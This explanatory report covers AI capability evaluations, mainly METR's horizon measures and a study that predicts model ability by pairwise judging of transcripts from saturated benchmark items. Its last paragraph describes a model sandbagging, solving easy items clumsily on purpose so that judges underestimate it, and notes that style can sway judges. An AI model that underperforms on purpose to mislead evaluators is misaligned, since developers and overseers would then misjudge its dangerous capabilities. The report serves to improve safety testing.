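METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did less well on tasks that required judgement than on coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

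These tasks cover parts of AI research that a quick automatic grader misses, and models are far from the maximum on them. But METR's researchers have to judge the evaluation designs by hand, which is slow and makes the result depend on their standards. A model could also gain or lose marks for how persuasively it presents an idea, which hardly matters when a program checks whether code works.

METR has also tried measuring cost instead of time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors had spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and the models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The measure counts small gains and has no hardest item, so it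 could keep working as models improve. So far it covers only one contest, and the figure for human spending comes from two interviews and an AI model's estimates.

Even an accurate horizon on METR's tasks might not apply to ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Naam finds that models manage much shorter tasks in practice, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks. If a developer's cut-off refers to research as people actually do it, a benchmark horizon overstates the model's ability, so a developer who relies on it errs towards caution.

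The time horizon comes closer to measuring a dangerous ability than the Epoch index does, since its tasks include machine-learning research and hacking. But it combines these with general software work and has no biology tasks.

### What solved items still reveal

Two models that solve the same item get the same score, even if one found the answer directly and the other tried several wrong approaches first. The transcript, which records a model's reasoning, messages and tool use, shows this difference. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, published in October 2026, tested whether transcripts of correct answers can predict how a model will do on harder items.

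The researchers simulated saturation using older models and tests. They grouped models by half-year of release and used each group to predict the abilities of the next. An item counted as saturated if the three strongest models in the earlier group all answered it correctly. The remaining, harder items measured the newer models' true ability. The prediction methods used no results from those harder items, only transcripts of saturated items that a model had solved.

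The main experiment covered 16 target models from late 2025 and early 2026 in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity items came from Cybench and another set of hacking-competition tasks. Nearly all of the work used open-weight models, because their reasoning is visible.

The most successful method was pairwise judging. A language model from the earlier group reads two correct transcripts for the same item and decides which came from the more capable model. It sees each pair in both orders, in case it favours whichever transcript comes first. To turn its choices into an ability estimate, the researchers measure how often it picks the stronger of two older models whose abilities they know. They then use the relationship between those abilities and the judge's choices to place the new model.

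For example, suppose the judge normally prefers the stronger model 73% of the time when two models differ by one unit of ability. If the judge prefers a new model to an older one in 73 of 100 comparisons, the new model is probably about one unit more capable. The final estimate averages many such comparisons with different older models.

Pairwise judging had an average squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for the baseline, which used only the saturated scores. Three other methods had errors between 0.86 and 1.01, and overall none was reliably better than the baseline. One used simple features such as length and hedging words, another used a numerical summary of the text, and the third used a judge that rated one transcript at a time.

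#### How strong the result is

The baseline is easy to beat. Because every model has the same score on saturated items, the baseline assigns each new model the average ability of the previous group, which assumes no progress for half a year. A stronger baseline would assign each new model the actual average ability of the new group. Based on the abilities that the study lists for coding models, this baseline's error would have been about 0.6 in late 2025 and 0.1 in early 2026.

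Pairwise judging had errors of 0.17 in late 2025 and 0.11 in early 2026. In late 2025, the judge could distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. In early 2026, when the models were closer together, it did about as well as someone who knew only how far the group had advanced. Even that would be useful to a developer, who can't know a new model's true ability in advance.

The simulated saturation was also fairly mild, because weaker models could still fail items that the top three had solved. When the researchers kept only items that every model in the period had solved, the error of pairwise judging rose from 19% to 49% of the baseline's error. The figure was 19% in coding, 40% in cybersecurity, 81% in mathematics and 118% in science, where judging was no better than the baseline. Judging may work better in coding because agents can solve the same task in very different ways, whereas two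 correct answers to a science question may leave little to compare.

#### Removing reasoning or tool use

To find out which parts of a transcript matter, the researchers removed one kind of content at a time and repeated the judging on a smaller set of items. The table gives average squared errors.

| Field | Score-only baseline | Judging full transcripts | Without reasoning | Without tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
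| Coding | 2.14 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Science | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.94 | No tools used |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.31 | 0.51 | No tools used |

Without reasoning, errors more than tripled in coding, cybersecurity and science. Errors also rose in mathematics, but that rise could be due to chance. Tool use mattered a great deal in cybersecurity but not in coding, although it made up about half of the transcripts in both.

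These results favour developers over outside testers, because developers can read their own models' full reasoning but usually hide it from customers. The method still beat the baseline on all six closed models tested with their reasoning hidden, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. However, those tests covered only coding, where judging still works fairly well without reasoning.

#### The first reasoning models

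The method failed in early 2025, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared in the data. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the mathematical ability of all five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The judges' average squared error was 6.20 for these models, compared with 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. Hiding the reasoning cut the error only to 3.37.

A model two to three units stronger than predicted would succeed roughly 90% of the time, instead of 50%, on an item matched to its predicted ability. Underestimating ability is the dangerous error for a test meant to rule out a capability, and it happened just when ability jumped. A developer can't know beforehand whether its next model will work differently enough to cause the same error.

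The method is also less reliable when the comparison models are old. In science, the error for models from early 2026 was 0.25 when the researchers compared them with models from late 2025, but 10.39 when they compared them with models from 2023. Transcripts can therefore extend the life of an old test, but developers would still have to keep measuring recent models on hard, unsaturated items.

#### Whether a transcript estimate could serve as a cut-off

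An average squared error of 0.26 means a typical error of about half a unit. To be reasonably sure that a hacking model's ability was below a cut-off, a developer would need an estimate about one unit below it. According to the study's figures, average cybersecurity ability rose by about 0.9 units between late 2025 and early 2026, so this margin would equal about half a year of progress, even if the new model resembled the old ones.

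Transcripts also seem to reflect general ability more than specific skills. Coding transcripts predicted cybersecurity ability almost as well as cybersecurity transcripts did, and transcripts from either field predicted science and mathematics ability about as well as transcripts from those subjects did. Transcripts might therefore fail to identify a model that is unusually good at one kind of attack. The study included no dangerous-biology tests, and its predictions for science were among its least accurate, so accurate predictions for virology questions would be surprising.

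Unlike a test score, an estimate from transcripts still works beyond the hardest solved item. Pairwise judging didn't become less accurate as the model being judged got further ahead of the strongest comparison model, at least for leads within half a year. It is also cheap, at roughly $55 to $105 for each group of eight new models.

A more serious problem is that style can sway the judge. In one published example, two models answered the same physics question correctly, and the judge preferred the one that wrote out a proof, missing a mistake in it. Length and wording can't explain the overall result, because methods based on them did much worse. But using more items sometimes made the estimates worse, which suggests that some judges had consistent biases that don't average out.

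A model that gives short answers could therefore look weaker than it is, as Mythos 5 did when its shorter answers lost points on a virology task. A model trying to hide its ability could solve easy items clumsily on purpose but still get them all right, so its score would not reveal the attempt. A developer could test how much style affects the estimate by telling a strong model to imitate a weaker one's style and measuring how far its estimated ability falls.
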